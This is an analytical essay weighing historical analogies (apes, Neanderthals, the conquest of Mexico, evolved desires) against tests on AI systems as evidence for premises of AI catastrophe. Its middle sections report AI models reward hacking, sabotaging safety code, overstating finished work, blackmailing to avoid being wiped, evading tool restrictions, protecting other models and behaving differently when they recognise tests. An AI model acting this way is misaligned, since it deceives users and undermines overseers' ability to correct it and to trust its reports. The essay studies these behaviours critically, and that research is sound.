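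Suppose a friend's car breaks down, and you own the same model. You have some reason to worry about yours. Then a mechanic discovers that your friend had put diesel in the car, which runs on petrol. If you have only ever used petrol, you can stop worrying. If you used diesel yesterday, you should worry because diesel damages petrol engines, which would be true even if your friend's car had never existed.

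In this example, the diesel screens off the breakdown, meaning that once you know about the diesel, the breakdown no longer changes the probability that your own car will fail. Pope claims that the loss of learning and its removal by culture together screen off the human jump in the same way. His rule requires that this mechanism not apply to AI, but that requirement only affects what we should predict. Even if the mechanism did apply, we could set human history aside and reason from the mechanism, which is the redundancy that Davies and Russell warned about.

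Once we fully know the mechanism behind a source case and what causes that mechanism, the case has no further value as evidence. It may still help people understand or remember the mechanism.

Pope's rule gives the wrong answer when the explanation is uncertain. If the mechanic only suspects diesel, your friend's breakdown is still some evidence of a fault in the model.

It can also go wrong when the case is one example of a broader pattern. Perhaps your friend used diesel because the maker had put a misleading label on the fuel cap. You have never made that mistake, but you now know the maker is careless with labels, and your car may have other misleading ones. Mowshowitz likewise treated the landmines as a sign of what companies in general might do.

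Many reference classes are useful for this reason. A builder may have an explanation for every late project. One site flooded, and another lost its main supplier. Neither problem is likely to recur in the same form, but the next project will probably be late too, since something usually goes wrong. Mowshowitz is right that a forecaster would be mistaken to discard each project as evidence after explaining it.

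The human species is only one case, but a commenter on Pope's essay suggested that it had at least two sudden jumps in capability. Early humans far surpassed other human species, and much later, farming societies far surpassed other human groups. If Pope's account explains only the earlier jump, the later one might point to something more general about intelligence. Farming also began independently in several parts of the world, so it probably wasn't a fluke. But farming supported more people, who could discover more and pass more on, so the later jump may well have been the same cultural process speeding up. That makes it better evidence about culture than about intelligence in general.

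### How well anyone understands the human case

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, argues in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* that Pope's rule doesn't apply because nobody knows the mechanism. Many animals pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams that change their descendants' environment. In one part of a monkey's brain, about 10 per cent of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit thinks these neurons could help pass a lot of information from parent to child. If monkeys already had such a good way to pass on information, it is odd that they left such a large benefit unused.

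He suggests that something else may have changed first and made it worthwhile to pass on more culture. It could have been fire, which reduced the energy people spent on digestion, or symbolic language, or better cooperation. The present differences between humans and chimpanzees can't settle which change came first, because thousands of generations of living with culture have changed human genes. Similarly, the differences between chihuahuas and wolves don't explain why the ancestors of chihuahuas became pets.

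Pope replied that the channels other animals use are full, so they give each generation the same advantage over what its genes provide, while human culture can keep adding to what it passes on. He also said that his account allows factors besides culture to have been necessary, as long as the jump also required a vast store of wasted learning. He sees no comparable store in AI.

This reply makes the account harder to refute but less precise. Kulveit compares language to plugging a modem into an old telephone line, which lets the same wire carry far more. If human capability grew rapidly because of an improvement like that, one good idea might also cause a jump in AI capability, and the amount of computing power that developers waste would be a poor guide to how close that jump is. As part of culture, people also do more than pass on knowledge. They test ideas, abandon the bad ones and build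 on the rest, and an AI that became much better at this might improve quickly even if its training had wasted very little.

Kulveit also suspects that AI training has a large loss of information to remove. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4 and then opened a new chat, the model would have no record of the idea. Models lose what they work out in conversations, which people often remember. Developers can recover part of this by training later models on the outputs of earlier ones, as Pope noted in 2023. The loss may be substantial, but Kulveit doesn't show that it is close to the billionfold difference in Pope's account of evolution.

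Models that reason at length before answering may have brought AI closer to Pope's conditions, since a great deal now happens between weight updates. But developers can train on the reasoning itself, while evolution can't copy an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The comparison would become closer if developers stopped training on the reasoning, or if models came to reason in a form that people couldn't read.

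Pope's account is therefore plausible but far from established, and it only partly screens off the human case, which remains weak evidence. Kulveit is sceptical of drawing strong conclusions about AI from human evolution, including about sudden jumps. His uncertainty about the mechanism is a reason not to rule out such jumps, but it gives little reason to expect one.

### AI research in 2026

In 2023, Pope described two hypothetical routes to very fast progress, one of which was AI systems that speed up AI research. Such systems now exist. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It adds that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

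The most thorough outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

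Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup in research labour. Capabilities also depend on computing power for training, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, she estimates that the present speedup in labour is perhaps ten times, but considers this very uncertain.

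Cotra writes that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though he allows that one could appear. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) doubts that self-improving AI will lead to such a takeoff.

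Both sides of the 2023 exchange can claim some support from this. Mowshowitz expected AI systems to greatly accelerate AI research once they could do the work of human researchers, and they have begun to accelerate it. Pope also expected AI to speed up AI research, but he predicted a much smaller jump than culture gave humans, and a doubling is far smaller than a factor of 100,000. These results are also early. Modern humans existed for well over 200,000 years before they started farming, so someone who saw only the beginning of the human takeoff would have badly underestimated it.

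However, the acceleration doesn't show that human history was a good guide. Early humans couldn't redesign their brains, whereas AI systems are now helping to design their successors. Soares regarded self-improvement as only one possible route to a sharp left turn, and pointed out that humans had outstripped other animals without it. Cotra's forecast relies on measurements of AI progress and on assumptions about research, none of which come from human evolution. A forecaster with those measurements needs the human case much less to predict how fast AI will improve. The measurements don't show whether AI systems will keep behaving well as they improve, which is the other half of Soares's prediction.

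### What would have to carry over

To support that half, the argument assumes the proxy premise. If training had given an AI real concern for people, greater ability would help it act on that concern. Human history gives no reason to think the concern would fade, since people's love for their children survived the invention of farming and rockets. Growing abilities weakened the connection between human drives and the spread of genes, but a similar effect in an AI would be alarming only if its good behaviour had depended on such a connection.

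The case supports the claim that a slow process can produce a learner whose abilities then grow much faster than the process can respond. This counters the argument that AI progress must stay gradual because each training step is small. The case isn't evidence about who would win a conflict between people and AI, although a sudden AI advantage would leave people less time to prepare for one.

Humans overtook the other apes, came to want things other than the spread of their genes, and gained abilities too fast for selection to keep up. These are parts of the history of a single species, not separate cases, so someone who has already taken human dominance and human desires into account has used much of the evidence from the rapid growth of human capability.

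For step 4 to follow from human history, AI would need an untapped source of improvement comparable to what animals learn but lose when they die. Automated research or a way for models to remember what they work out in conversations might be such a source. How much either could add depends on facts about AI systems, such as how quickly good research ideas run out. Nobody can learn those facts by studying early humans.

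## Tests of the same premises on AI systems

Researchers can learn some of those facts by training AI systems and watching what they do. These tests bear on the same premises as the historical cases, but they don't require researchers to show first that a language model resembles the animals or people in those cases. They also allow controlled experiments, because a laboratory can train the same model twice with one thing changed. Researchers can't rerun human evolution that way to see whether people would still like sugar.

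Direct tests still rely on the premise that their results carry over to the systems people worry about, which would be much more capable than the ones researchers have tested. If a present model behaves well only because it has no realistic way of behaving badly, its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a more capable model would behave.

### Learning the wrong target

The best-known early test of the proxy premise used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned to go right, which during training had always earned the same reward as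 going for the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a small percentage of the training levels, the agent made this mistake much less often.

The agent learned a proxy, but a small change in training prevented most of the problem. The researchers could make that change because they knew which two things they had allowed to occur together, which developers of large models often don't know about their own training.

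The CoinRun agent also had no representation of what its designers intended. Language models usually have one, so they are a fairer test of whether proxy goals will persist in advanced AI.

AI systems do learn proxies, and the clearest examples are of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Coding tasks are prone to it because they are usually scored by automatic tests, and a program can sometimes pass by making the testing software quit before it reports a failure. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the side effects of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They took a model that had learned from ordinary text, gave it information about several such tricks, and trained it on coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable and that Anthropic had used in developing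 Claude.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. It left the code alone in the other 88 per cent of trials, so CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* goes too far in calling such a model broadly malicious, though its behaviour did get worse. After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself.

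The most informative result came from a small change to the instructions the model saw during training. When the developers told the model that cheating was acceptable, it cheated as much as before, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The same rewarded behaviour had produced different tendencies, which is good evidence for the reasoning behind the proxy premise, that rewarding a system's behaviour doesn't determine what it will do in other situations. The result is also encouraging, because the developers found a simple way to influence the outcome, and natural selection had no equivalent.

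Only the cheating is strictly an example of a proxy. The model pursued passing the tests, which had gone along with writing working code. Nobody had rewarded sabotage, even by accident. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so learning to cheat also led it to behave badly in other ways. Training can therefore go wrong in a way that has no parallel among moths and foxes.

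The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, since the researchers had told the model about the tricks and picked tasks where they worked. Records of real use are a better guide to frequency. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote code for real users. A language model judged whether the agent had overstated its success, for example by calling unfinished work done, and whether it had weakened monitoring or review without permission. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

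Severe overselling appeared in 1.8 per cent of sessions in a public collection, and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9 per cent. In sessions from Transluce, which published the study, the figures were 0.1 per cent and zero. Zhang warns against comparing models on this data because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

Overselling fits the proxy premise well, since work that only looks finished usually gets the same score as finished work. But agents may also oversell because people do and the models learned from human writing. Most sessions contained no severe case of either fault, so training had produced agents that usually did roughly what their users wanted.

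### Whether good behaviour carries over

If training mostly instils proxies, good behaviour that a model learns in one setting should often fail in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* with three fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns from a company's emails that a man is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22 per cent of trials, averaged over the three dilemmas.

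The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When they used examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, or 1 per cent with nearly three times as much text.

The researchers got the same improvement from about one twenty-eighth as much text by using conversations in which the *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As a last step in preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably.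 Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets scores.

These results count against a strong reading of the proxy premise. Developers trained a model to advise other people, and it then behaved better when it was itself under threat. Models can generalize beyond their immediate training target in the way developers hoped.

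The same work contains evidence on the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. A low score on the test was a sign of good character only if the model hadn't been trained to achieve it. Kutasov and colleagues consider such narrow training risky because it hides misalignment without removing much of it.

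They also changed their explanation for the blackmail. They had considered whether some part of training was accidentally rewarding it, but now think training failed to prevent it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in one of the scenarios was named Claude than when it had another name. If this explanation is right, the blackmail was mostly imitation, so it is weak evidence for the proxy premise, though still a serious alignment failure.

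Success of the kind Kutasov and colleagues describe isn't yet routine. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also works at Anthropic, where he studies what goes on inside models. He was giving a general judgement and didn't report a failure rate. His view doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and highlighted the ones that worked. Together, the two reports suggest that good behaviour sometimes carries over to very different situations, but that developers can't reliably predict when it will.

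On the proxy premise, the evidence from AI systems now clearly outweighs the evidence from natural selection. It comes from AI training itself, it includes successes as well as failures, and researchers have varied the suspected causes one at a time. It also supports a more moderate premise than the evolutionary case suggests. Training often produces tendencies that nobody intended, along with many that developers did intend, and developers have found ways to reduce some of the bad ones. Evolutionary examples such as contraception and diet cola give someone who knows this little reason to become more worried.

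### Getting around restrictions

The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that agents will find access, resources and continued operation useful whatever their task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some modest examples. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

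Access helps with almost any task, so we would expect a tendency to take it if the thesis were true. But none of the four kinds of action was stockpiling resources for later or avoiding shutdown. Ignoring a restriction to finish a task may be objectionable, but it would be strange to infer from it a drive for control beyond the task.

The blackmail test comes closer to testing self-preservation. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests. It wrote in its reasoning that being wiped would end its ability to do so, and that using Kyle's affair against him was the most effective way to prevent this. Omohundro's chess-playing robot would resist being switched off for the same reason. After the training on advice, a model in the same position still listed blackmail as an option, but it called this a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepted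 the shutdown. It identified blackmail as useful but didn't use it, just as Thorstad doesn't rob banks even though the money would be useful to him.

The test conditions also unusually favoured blackmail, because the designers had supplied a strong goal, an imminent threat and a secret that could be used as leverage. When Anthropic first published such tests in 2025, it had seen no evidence of this behaviour in real deployments.

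Some later misconduct fits the thesis less well. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic describes models that disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. Protecting another model doesn't obviously help with most assigned tasks. If the models were pursuing some goal of their own, the cases are more relevant to how training shapes goals than to which means are useful for all goals.

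AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that the thesis fits language models poorly, because they acquired most of their abilities by imitating human writing and so should have roughly human goals. They became excellent reasoners without becoming maximizers, which we would not have expected from the classic arguments. Peter Salib, one of the essay's writers, has also argued that an AI might hesitate to build a more powerful successor, because it would have no guarantee that the successor shared its goals.

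The essay acknowledges that a second phase of training could pull reasoning models away from the human-like goals they got from imitation. This phase rewards correct answers to difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned in a similar way and plays in a style that people find alien.

Events in 2026 give this warning some support. When Anthropic investigated its cybersecurity incidents, it found that models had done harm while narrowly pursuing assigned tasks, the sort of fault that heavy training on results might produce. But Anthropic then recreated one of the situations in which Claude Mythos 5 had behaved badly and tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. If training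 on results inevitably made models more ruthless, the newer ones should have been worse, unless better safety training offset the effect.

Cortés sought power without being a maximizer, and an AI could too. The argument against maximizers rules out an AI that consumes everything for the sake of a trivial goal, but AI systems could still want roughly what ambitious people want.

Direct tests of AI systems also provide stronger evidence about instrumental convergence than the historical cases do, mainly because the historical cases provided so little. Those cases involved people with ordinary human motives, whereas researchers can give a model almost any task and see which means it uses. But an assigned task isn't a final goal, and all the Claude models have had similar training in how to behave, so nobody has yet observed capable agents with radically different final goals. The tests support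 the claim that AI agents sometimes pursue useful means without permission, but they provide very little support for what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the version of instrumental convergence that the argument for catastrophe needs.

### Ability without opposition

It is much harder to test whether AI systems could take control from people who resist. The most impressive relevant results come from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models compromised its most difficult simulated company network unaided in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

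Breaking into networks would help anyone trying to seize power, so this result is evidence for the route that Bales and colleagues call supercapability. Network intrusion evidently leaves considerable room for improvement, though Grace suggested that some tasks leave little. The result also gives some support to the step from greater intelligence to better tools, which the conquests couldn't support, since more capable general-purpose models were much better at breaking in.

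Outside such narrow domains, greater ability has had a smaller effect on what people get done. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't rise to match. Making software that people use also requires deciding what is worth building, checking that it works and persuading others to try it, so a faster programmer may just wait longer for the people doing those jobs.

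Neither of these findings measures control over people who resist, though they seem to support opposite sides of the dispute about the power premise. The simulated network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A real company might notice the intrusion, disconnect its machines, restore its backups and use its own AI systems. Even taking over all of a company's computers would not give the models control over its staff, who could still leave the building.

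In the software study, nobody was resisting. Progress was slow because it depended on other people's work and interest. A hostile AI couldn't count on getting either, so bottlenecks might be worse for it. But an AI that didn't care about quality or customers could skip some of the steps that slow down a software company. Figures on releases and downloads can't show which effect would be larger.

A more informative test would set an AI against people who knew about it, had good AI tools themselves and could switch machines off. Researchers can run small tests like this, but nobody can safely run one on the scale of a society. The power premise is therefore the one premise on which direct evidence does not yet outweigh the historical cases. The conquest of Mexico was at least a real struggle in which a large society fought back and lost. Part of the reason, though, is that there is so little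 direct evidence, and that doesn't make the historical cases any stronger.

### From present models to much stronger ones

Many of these results come from tests that the models may have recognized as tests. In 2025, Anthropic told Claude to work out whether it was in a test or in real use before it acted. It misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gives a similar example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but it had also become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic had also trained the model on similar dilemmas, so its low rate of blackmail may reflect that training or its recognition of the tests, and not only good character.

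Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction. The models that most often misjudged a test's purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

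Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident may have had the same problem. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful in a real network, or they might have learned to say that their surroundings were simulated before doing what they would have done anyway.

A known bias is easier to correct for if its direction is also known. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic published little or nothing on whether awareness of a test made Claude Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. By the company's own measure, this awareness influenced some substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audits of the model, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

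Reading a model's written reasoning can help settle such questions, but Lindsey expects this to become less reliable. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. His team is therefore putting more work into methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly.

Belyaev's silver foxes did not work out what he was measuring and adjust their behavior to match, as an AI system might. In this respect, the evidence from animals is easier to interpret than the evidence from AI, although it is not direct evidence about AI.

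Even perfect tests of present models would leave doubt about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) wrote that most current language models seemed to him pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on careful reflection and what an average person would, he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future models. These views are consistent because researchers have only observed models in circumstances where people could correct them afterwards.

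Kutasov and colleagues are cautious for more practical reasons. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models. Larger models improved too, but the team has no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

Developers can check such extrapolations by using one model's test results to predict how the next, more capable model will behave in real use, and then seeing whether they were right. A long run of correct predictions would make extrapolation more trustworthy, up to the first model that could prevent its developers from responding when a prediction proves wrong.

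## What each case assumes and what it shows

History can contribute most on the power premise, because tests on AI systems have produced little direct evidence about it. Its contribution depends partly on how the five historical cases relate to one another.

The table below treats each case as an argument for the conclusion it most directly suggests. The case of the apes suggests that AI will end up in control, the Neanderthals that a modest lead would be enough for AI to displace people, and the conquests that a small AI could take over. Evolved desires suggest that AI systems will want things their developers didn't intend. The rapid growth of human capability suggests that an AI's good behaviour won't last once its abilities increase sharply. A catastrophe requires AI systems that both want the wrong things and get their way, so a case that had to establish catastrophe by itself would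 assume every premise it didn't support.

"Both" means a case supports part of a premise and assumes the rest. "Silent" means it neither assumes nor supports the premise.

| | Orthogonality | Instrumental convergence | Power | Proxy | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great apes | Silent: no step about goals | Assumes: AI must have a reason to take what people use | Both: humans who shared knowledge gained control, but AI's advantage may be of another kind | Silent: nobody trained humans to serve apes | Assumes: it must not matter that people design AI |
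| Neanderthals | Silent: no step about goals | Assumes: AI must compete for what people need | Assumes: people infer lower intelligence from the extinction | Silent: nobody trained the newcomers | Assumes: AI must be as hard to keep out as migrants were |
| Conquests | Silent: the conquerors had ordinary human goals | Assumes: AI must have its own reason to seize control | Both: better tools brought control, but intelligence must bring better tools | Silent: nobody trained the conquerors | Assumes: the causes of Spanish success must recur |
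| Evolved desires | Both: people who understand selection keep their own goals, but a superintelligence would have to as well | Silent: the case is about final goals | Silent: no contest took place | Supports: one powerful optimizer produced proxies | Assumes: training must shape goals as selection did |
| Growth of capability | Both: human drives outlasted the growth in ability, but an AI's would have to as well | Assumes: a more capable AI must come to resist shutdown | Silent: the case is about speed, not about who wins | Assumes: the AI's good behaviour must have depended on a proxy | Assumes: AI must have a large untapped source of improvement |

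The comparisons with apes, Neanderthals and the conquests all depend on the power premise, so a reader who rejects it can't use any of them as an argument about AI. The Neanderthal comparison is the weakest. The other two support different parts of the premise, since intelligence gave humans better tools than apes, and better tools let the Spaniards conquer Mexico. They are hard to combine into one argument about AI, because apes hardly accumulate knowledge, whereas people and AI systems both do.

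The argument from growing capability needs the proxy premise, and evolved desires are the historical evidence for that premise. The case from evolved desires doesn't depend on the argument about capability in return. Showing that training doesn't work like selection therefore weakens both, but a critic who explains only the jump in human ability, as Pope did with culture, leaves the evidence about desires intact.

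Evolved desires and the conquests are the most nearly independent pair. Even their transfer premises could each be true without the other. Evolved desires requires that training shape goals as selection did, and the conquests require that a struggle between people and AI resemble a war between human societies. The two cases do share one assumption that isn't in the table, the theoretical argument's first premise that people will build capable AI systems that act to achieve goals. Neither case would apply if AI remained a passive tool.

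This independence helps less than one might hope, because the two cases support different steps of the argument. A suspect's motive and his key to the house are independent pieces of evidence, but the key doesn't help show that he had a motive. Likewise, the Cortés case gives someone who expects AI systems to have good goals no reason to think otherwise.

None of the five cases supports its transfer premise or could establish it, because whether AI resembles the source case depends on facts about AI. If a pattern held in many very different settings, that would be some reason to expect it in a new one, but all five cases come from the history of our own species.

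No case gives much support to the instrumental convergence thesis either, which is more surprising. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, points out that history can test the thesis because it has implications for how any intelligent being should behave. That is right in principle, but these cases test it only on people with ordinary human motives.

### Rules, possibilities and pictures

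People cite these cases for different purposes. The most ambitious is to support a general rule. *Wizards and prophets of AI* reduces the pessimists' argument to the rule that "the superior intelligence is always in control", which implies that people will lose control once AI is more intelligent than they are. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than leopards but don't control them, so the rule is false as stated. Replacing "always" with "often" would fix this, but we would then need to know how often the more intelligent side is in control.

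Freitas-Groff gathered several classes of events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, such as the appearance of a newly capable species, and estimated how often extinction had followed or would follow. His average chance of extinction over fifty years is 6.7 per cent for species facing a newly capable one. That average includes the many large animals that died out soon after humans reached them. For humanity's known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism, his average over the same period is about 0.005 per cent. His starting estimate for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranged from 5 to 60 per cent.

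Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep picking a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that we can at least see which classes a high or low estimate depends on. He finds that the more we rely on what humans did to other animals, the more we should worry. His approach improves on most uses of the analogies by counting the species that survived as well as the ones that died out. But he can't say which class is right for AI without some theory of what AI will be like.

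A historical case can be used more modestly as an existence proof, which shows that something can happen by pointing to a time when it did. Chalmers used evolution this way to argue that engineers could in principle produce human-level intelligence. The conquest of Mexico similarly shows that a small group can end up ruling a much larger society.

The least ambitious use of an analogy is as an illustration, which helps people grasp an idea without giving them a reason to believe it. Carlsmith calls the comparison between species an intuition pump and refers readers elsewhere for a more rigorous argument. He also worries about what the comparison leaves out, and he describes two documentaries, *My Octopus Teacher*, in which a filmmaker gradually befriends a wild octopus, and *Grizzly Man*, about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears until one of them killed him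 and his girlfriend. Both films vividly show encounters with another kind of creature and encourage opposite attitudes, but neither is evidence for or against AI being dangerous.

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* warns that stories convey risks well but predict the future badly, because most have short, simple chains of causes and are too specific to be probable. An account of the fall of Tenochtitlan is a story of this kind if it mentions Cortés's cunning but leaves out his allies.

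### "Our only example"

People can easily slip from one use of an analogy to another. In Zack Davis's fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a pessimist called Doomimir promises an optimist called Simplicia empirical evidence that present methods of aligning AI will fail. He then offers human evolution. She had hoped for evidence about AI, and he replies that evolution is "our only example" of an optimization process that produced a general intelligence.

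Evolution is worth studying because it is perhaps the only example we have, but a single case isn't a reliable guide. If the only person known to have caught a disease died, a doctor with a new patient should read the notes very carefully, but would still know little about the death rate. Today's language models may count as a second example, and the evidence from them is mixed.

Doomimir uses the human case to refute what he calls the naive mirroring expectation, that a system trained on a reward will end up pursuing that reward. If the expectation is held as a rule for all optimizers, one counterexample disproves it, however different natural selection is from training. Simplicia immediately agrees and calls the expectation "a really dumb idea", but she rejects his further conclusion that developers can't rely on getting what they train for.

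Like MacAskill, she thinks developers can shape a mind in much more detail than natural selection could. She also thinks aliens watching early humans could have predicted that civilized people would care about sex, sugar and fun. If so, the human case gives weaker support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that trained preferences are almost impossible to foresee. But that prediction is easy to make in hindsight, and nobody made it at the time.

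Doomimir concedes that training sometimes generalizes as intended. He guesses that the shortest program for doing a certain kind of arithmetic correctly on numbers up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) would also work for larger numbers. So the disagreement is about which training methods generalize well, and a single historical case can't settle that.

His last argument barely relies on evolution. If human survival requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, only about one set of goals in 10³⁰ would be good enough. He thinks making models act more like humans might supply a few of those bits. Simplicia suspects that many more sets of goals would do. How many depends on what people could live with, which has nothing to do with how humans evolved to like sugar.

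### Thirteen risks and their precedents

James Miller's *Precedents for the unprecedented* (2026), written with extensive help from AI, collects far more cases. It describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and gives precedents for each, including the Praetorian Guard and shrimp farming. Miller wants to show people who dismiss these worries as fearmongering that similar things have already done serious harm. Only some of his precedents add information beyond illustrating his claims.

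One risk Miller describes is that people will treat powerful AI systems as loyal contractors and put them in charge of things that matter. His precedents include two slave armies. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and raised them in barracks as Janissaries, with no ties to anyone but the court. The Janissaries were highly disciplined for generations, but later they gained wealth and local connections in Istanbul, and they mutinied, blocked reforms and killed sultans. In Egypt, the Ayyubid sultans bought boys from the steppe and trained them as elite cavalry, called Mamluks. When one sultan died during a war, Mamluk officers controlled the main army, the forts and the treasury, and within a few years they had replaced the dynasty.

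These cases do add information. The sultans chose what their soldiers learned, trained them to be loyal, and ended up at their mercy, whereas human evolution had no deliberate trainer and the tame foxes never became powerful. The cases also show that trained loyalty can last for generations and then fail because the soldiers have acquired new interests, which we don't learn from the theoretical argument.

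The Mamluk boys had human desires for wealth and status that their training didn't create, so their disloyalty is poor evidence for the proxy premise. Language models might have picked up similar desires from human writing, but the Mamluk case doesn't show whether they did.

Miller also chose precedents in which things went wrong. Swiss soldiers have guarded the popes since 1506 without seizing the papacy, and Gurkhas from Nepal have served in British armies for two centuries without turning on Britain. We can't tell how often hired soldiers rebel by reading only about the ones who did. Miller agreed in a comment that including successful defences would have strengthened *Precedents for the unprecedented*. One of his own examples includes a successful defence, since Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissary corps in 1826 and his dynasty lasted for almost another century.

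The precedents for reward hacking add much less. In China, buyers estimated the protein in milk by measuring its nitrogen. Suppliers found that watered-down milk would pass the test if they added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical. Infants who drank the milk suffered kidney damage, and some died.

The milk scandal is a memorable illustration of how people can satisfy a measure while defeating its purpose. But researchers have already watched AI systems cheat on tests, so the scandal adds almost no evidence that they will. It doesn't support the proxy premise either, because the suppliers still wanted money, as they had before the test existed, and never came to want nitrogen for its own sake. Miller puts contraception under the same heading, although there people's own desires were the proxies.

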